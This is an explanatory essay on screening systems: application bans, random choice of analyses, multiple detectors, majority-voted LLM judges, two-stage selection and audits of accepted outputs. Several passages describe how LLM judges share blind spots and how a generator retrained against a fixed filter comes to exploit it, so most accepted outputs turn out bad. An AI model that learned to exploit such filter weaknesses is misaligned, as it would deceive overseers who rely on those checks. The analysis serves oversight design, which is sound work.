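A fee high enough to discourage weak proposals for a large prize may also exclude good applicants with little money. *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests* (Azrieli, 2024) analyses an alternative in which anyone whose proposal is rejected has to sit out the next round.

In the model, researchers have one new idea each round and know how good it is. A funded proposal brings a benefit *V*, and a rejected one brings a loss *C*. Without a ban, a researcher applies whenever the chance of winning is above

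*C* / (*C* + *V*).

If the prize is worth 50 times the loss, a 2% chance of success is enough to justify applying. As the prize grows, the chance needed falls toward zero and nearly everybody applies. Azrieli mentions BP's public call for ideas during the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. About 123,000 people responded, and more than 100 experts reviewed 43,000 suggestions, but the review produced little.

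With a ban, a rejected researcher also loses the chance to win in the next round. The value of that chance grows with the prize, but a fixed fee does not. Suppose the funder can support a tenth of all researchers each round, the prize is again 50 times the loss, and researchers value the next round at 97% of the current one. Azrieli's equations then put the threshold at about a 10% chance of winning, instead of 2%.

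A ban also makes winning easier for those who remain eligible, which encourages weaker proposals. The ban's deterrent effect outweighs this encouragement whenever the prize is large enough. With a smaller prize, the ban can lower the threshold for applying, which makes the funded proposals worse than they would be without a ban.

A successful ban removes the weakest proposals, but it also shuts out some researchers who happen to have an excellent idea in the round they miss. Researchers who usually have better ideas also become more cautious than others, because they have more to lose from missing a round.

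Very long bans leave so few researchers eligible that nearly all of them can win. Those researchers therefore apply with whatever idea they have, and the funded ideas are no better than average. In one of Azrieli's examples, a five-round ban deters more weak proposals than a one-round ban, but a 50-round ban deters fewer than either.

The model assumes that every idea is new and that its quality does not depend on earlier ones, so it does not cover resubmission. A ban on an automated generator would also have to stop its operator from returning under another name.

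### When tests cost almost nothing

Sekeres argues in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* that when analyses are easy to run, this undermines any fixed standard of evidence. An economist can often analyse the same data in hundreds of defensible ways, and language models make it easy to try them all. If a journal asks for three favourable analyses, the author can run many and submit the best three.

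Suppose half of all claims are true, a single analysis favours a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, and the results are independent.

| Analyses the author runs | False claims with at least three favourable results | Share of qualifying claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 46% | 69% |
| 100 | 88% | 53% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 50% |

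When 200 analyses have been run, the editor learns almost nothing from three favourable results, although the submitted paper looks the same as before. The editor could raise the required number of favourable results as the number of analyses grows, but would need to know how many analyses were run.

Sekeres proposes instead that the editor choose the analyses at random from a long list fixed in advance. If the editor picks ten and requires at least five to be favourable, a false claim passes about 0.006% of the time and a true one 99.4% of the time. These figures hold however many analyses the author ran beforehand, because the author could not choose which ones the editor would see.

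Choosing tests at random from a list of analyses prevents an author from reporting only the favorable results. This protection disappears if the author can write the list after seeing the results, or can try many claims and submit only the one that happens to do well on most analyses.

### Where the rejected proposals go

People may also submit a rejected proposal to another filter. Butler (2017), in *The Surprising Persistence of Bad Signals*, imagines five candy machines in a place with many counterfeit coins. Half of the counterfeits are the wrong size, and 80% conduct electricity differently from real coins. The two defects are independent. Customers try the machines in random order until one accepts their coin.

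If all five machines check size, they accept 50 of every 100 counterfeits, or ten each. Suppose one machine's owner installs the better detector, which checks conductivity. Twenty counterfeits come to that machine first, and it accepts four. The other 80 start elsewhere, and the size detectors reject 40 of them. Those 40 then reach the machine with the better detector, which accepts eight. It accepts 12 in total, two more than it did with the worse detector.

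The other owners are worse off too. The improved machine rejects 16 of the coins that come to it first, and eight of those are the right size, so the other four machines accept them. (Butler says six, but his percentages give eight.) Together, the five machines now accept 60 counterfeits instead of 50, because each counterfeit can be tried on two kinds of detector and has to pass only one.

If all five owners switched to the better detector, the total would fall to 20, or four each. But the first owner to switch loses. Butler suggests this is one reason lenders and colleges keep using the same imperfect scores.

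### Requiring every filter to accept

Different filters help when a proposal has to pass all of them. If each filter missed 5.9% of bad proposals and their mistakes were independent, two filters together would miss 0.35% and three would miss 0.02%. Pass rates for good proposals also multiply, so two filters that each accept 90% of good proposals together accept only 81%.

A second check loses most of its benefit when it misses the same bad proposals as the first. Running the example's filter a second time leaves 14.7 of the 17.7 bad proposals that passed the first time, and the accepted error share is 2.5%. A different filter that misses 30% of both plainly bad and disguised proposals would leave only 5.3, and the share would fall to 0.9%. This filter is far more useful as a second check, even though it would pass five times as many bad proposals as the first filter if both were run on the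 original proposals.

Language models make similar mistakes, so using several to check each other's work helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine leading models used as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

An extra check can also make results worse overall. Iyengar studied coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, with a language model checking their patches. When agents had one attempt per task, accepting only patches that the checker gave at least a 50% chance of being correct lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The checker rejected some correct patches, and the agents had no second attempt to replace them. This comparison treats an unsolved task and a wrong patch as equally bad, so the check might still be worthwhile if wrong patches did more harm than unsolved tasks.

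### Taking a majority vote

Repeating a check and taking a majority vote rejects fewer good proposals than requiring every check to pass. In the running example, using a majority of three checks instead of one raises the pass rate for good proposals from 90% to 97.2%, lowers the miss rate from 5.9% to 5.0%, and reduces the accepted error share from 2.7% to 2.2%. More checks would reduce that share only to 2.1%, because the 15 disguised proposals would still pass.

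A vote can also make things worse. Let *p*ₖ and *r*ₖ be the miss rate and pass rate for a majority of *k* checks. Iyengar's Proposition 2 shows that voting raises the accepted error share on a given task exactly when

*p*ₖ / *p*₁ > *r*ₖ / *r*₁,

that is, when it multiplies the acceptance of bad proposals by more than the acceptance of good ones. A higher miss rate alone is not enough, since the pass rate may rise by more.

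Voting makes the more likely verdict on an answer even more likely. A wrong answer with a 25% chance of passing one check has a 5% chance of passing a majority of nine, while one with a 75% chance of passing one check has a 95% chance. On the MATH-500 set of math problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of Iyengar's eight judges, so voting makes those answers more likely to pass.

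Iyengar measured the effect of nine calls to randomly chosen judges instead of one:

| Benchmark | Change in wrong answers accepted | Change in right answers accepted | Tasks where voting changed the accepted error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | × 1.05 | × 1.03 | Higher on 61% |
| GPQA (science questions) | × 0.75 | × 1.07 | Lower on 86% |

The harm on MATH-500 was slight. Averaged over tasks, the share of accepted answers that were right stayed at about 72%, and the share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, the share of questions solved was up to 4.8 points higher with nine calls.

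Judge calls also use computing power that could produce more answers. When a call used as much computing power as an answer, always using nine calls did worse than the best split between calls and answers, as judged in hindsight. The gap was 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA. With one call, the gap was 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.6 on GPQA. A small trial with known right answers can show which kind of task a system is facing. Iyengar's method uses such a trial to choose the split, and its gap was less than 0.1 points on both benchmarks.

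### How a more accurate second stage can hurt

Adding a screening stage can lower quality even if its errors are smaller than the first stage's and independent of them. *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) describes a government that has enough preventive treatment for 5% of a population and wants to treat the people most at risk. Risk is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A cheap test measures it with an error of up to 0.25 in either direction, and a better test has an error of up to 0.2.

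The government could treat the 5% who score highest on the cheap test, or it could give the better test to the top 10% and treat the half who score highest on that. The second method does worse. In this example, the calculated average risk among those treated is 0.925 after one test and 0.922 after two. If the government can treat only 3% and give the better test to 6%, the averages are 0.942 and 0.935.

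The number of treatments is fixed, so the first stage has to admit more people than a single test would for the second stage to have anyone to reject. Some of these extra people have a lower risk than anyone the single test would have accepted, and they can still be treated if the second test overestimates their risk. The final choice also ignores the first score, so people who barely made the top 10% on the cheap test have the same standing as people who scored extremely high.

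These losses are small, and a government could avoid them by combining both scores. It could then always do at least as well as with the cheap test alone, since it could ignore the second score. The result matters for organisations that pass only a list of survivors from one stage to the next, as many do when hiring.

Lagziel and Lehrer prove that when places are scarce enough, one stage selects better than two under fairly general conditions, including that each stage makes a substantial share of the rejections. When most candidates can pass, two stages are better. In the treatment example, this happens when there is enough treatment for more than about 70% of people. If there are many lenient stages, each rejecting only a few of the worst candidates, the final selection can approach the one the government would make without measurement errors, which one strict stage cannot achieve. However,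 this requires new, independent errors at every stage, which a filter with blind spots cannot provide.

### Auditing what the filter accepted

None of these measures shows how many bad outputs are getting through now. The most direct way to find out is to check a random sample of accepted outputs against a better standard, such as a much larger test suite or careful expert review. This may be too slow or expensive for every proposal but practical for a few hundred.

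The share of bad outputs in the sample estimates the accepted error share without separate estimates of *b*, *p* and *r*. If 300 randomly chosen outputs are all good, the accepted error share is below 1% with 95% confidence. Estimating the running example's 2.7% to within one percentage point takes about 1,000 outputs.

Testing the filter on a stored set of bad proposals measures its miss rate on those proposals, which can differ from its miss rate on the ones the generator currently makes. In the retraining example, the filter never changes, so it would miss 5.9% of the original bad proposals in every round. By the fortieth round, though, it misses 99% of the generator's current bad proposals, and about 52% of accepted outputs are bad. An audit of just 20 accepted outputs would find about ten bad ones.

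Published error rates have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all the rates in their survey were measured on fixed sets of outputs, while a filter used in training is applied to outputs that keep changing. They suspect that the published figures understate how often training produces errors that the generator can exploit, though nobody has measured this directly.

Audits also make errors, and false alarms matter most when bad outputs are rare. If 2.7% of accepted outputs are bad, an auditor who catches 90% of bad outputs but wrongly flags 2% of good ones will flag 4.4% of them. Reviewing the flagged outputs again removes most of the false alarms with little extra work. Bad outputs that the auditor misses are harder to correct for. If the audit's better standard shares the filter's blind spots, the audit will miss the same bad outputs that the filter accepted, and its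 results will be falsely reassuring.

A random audit can also easily miss rare disasters. The developer at the permission prompt approved about 9,700 commands, of which about nine were dangerous. An audit of 300 approved commands has about a one-in-four chance of including at least one of the nine. If developers train the generator on the audit's verdicts, they need another test, kept out of training, to find out what now gets past both the filter and the audit.
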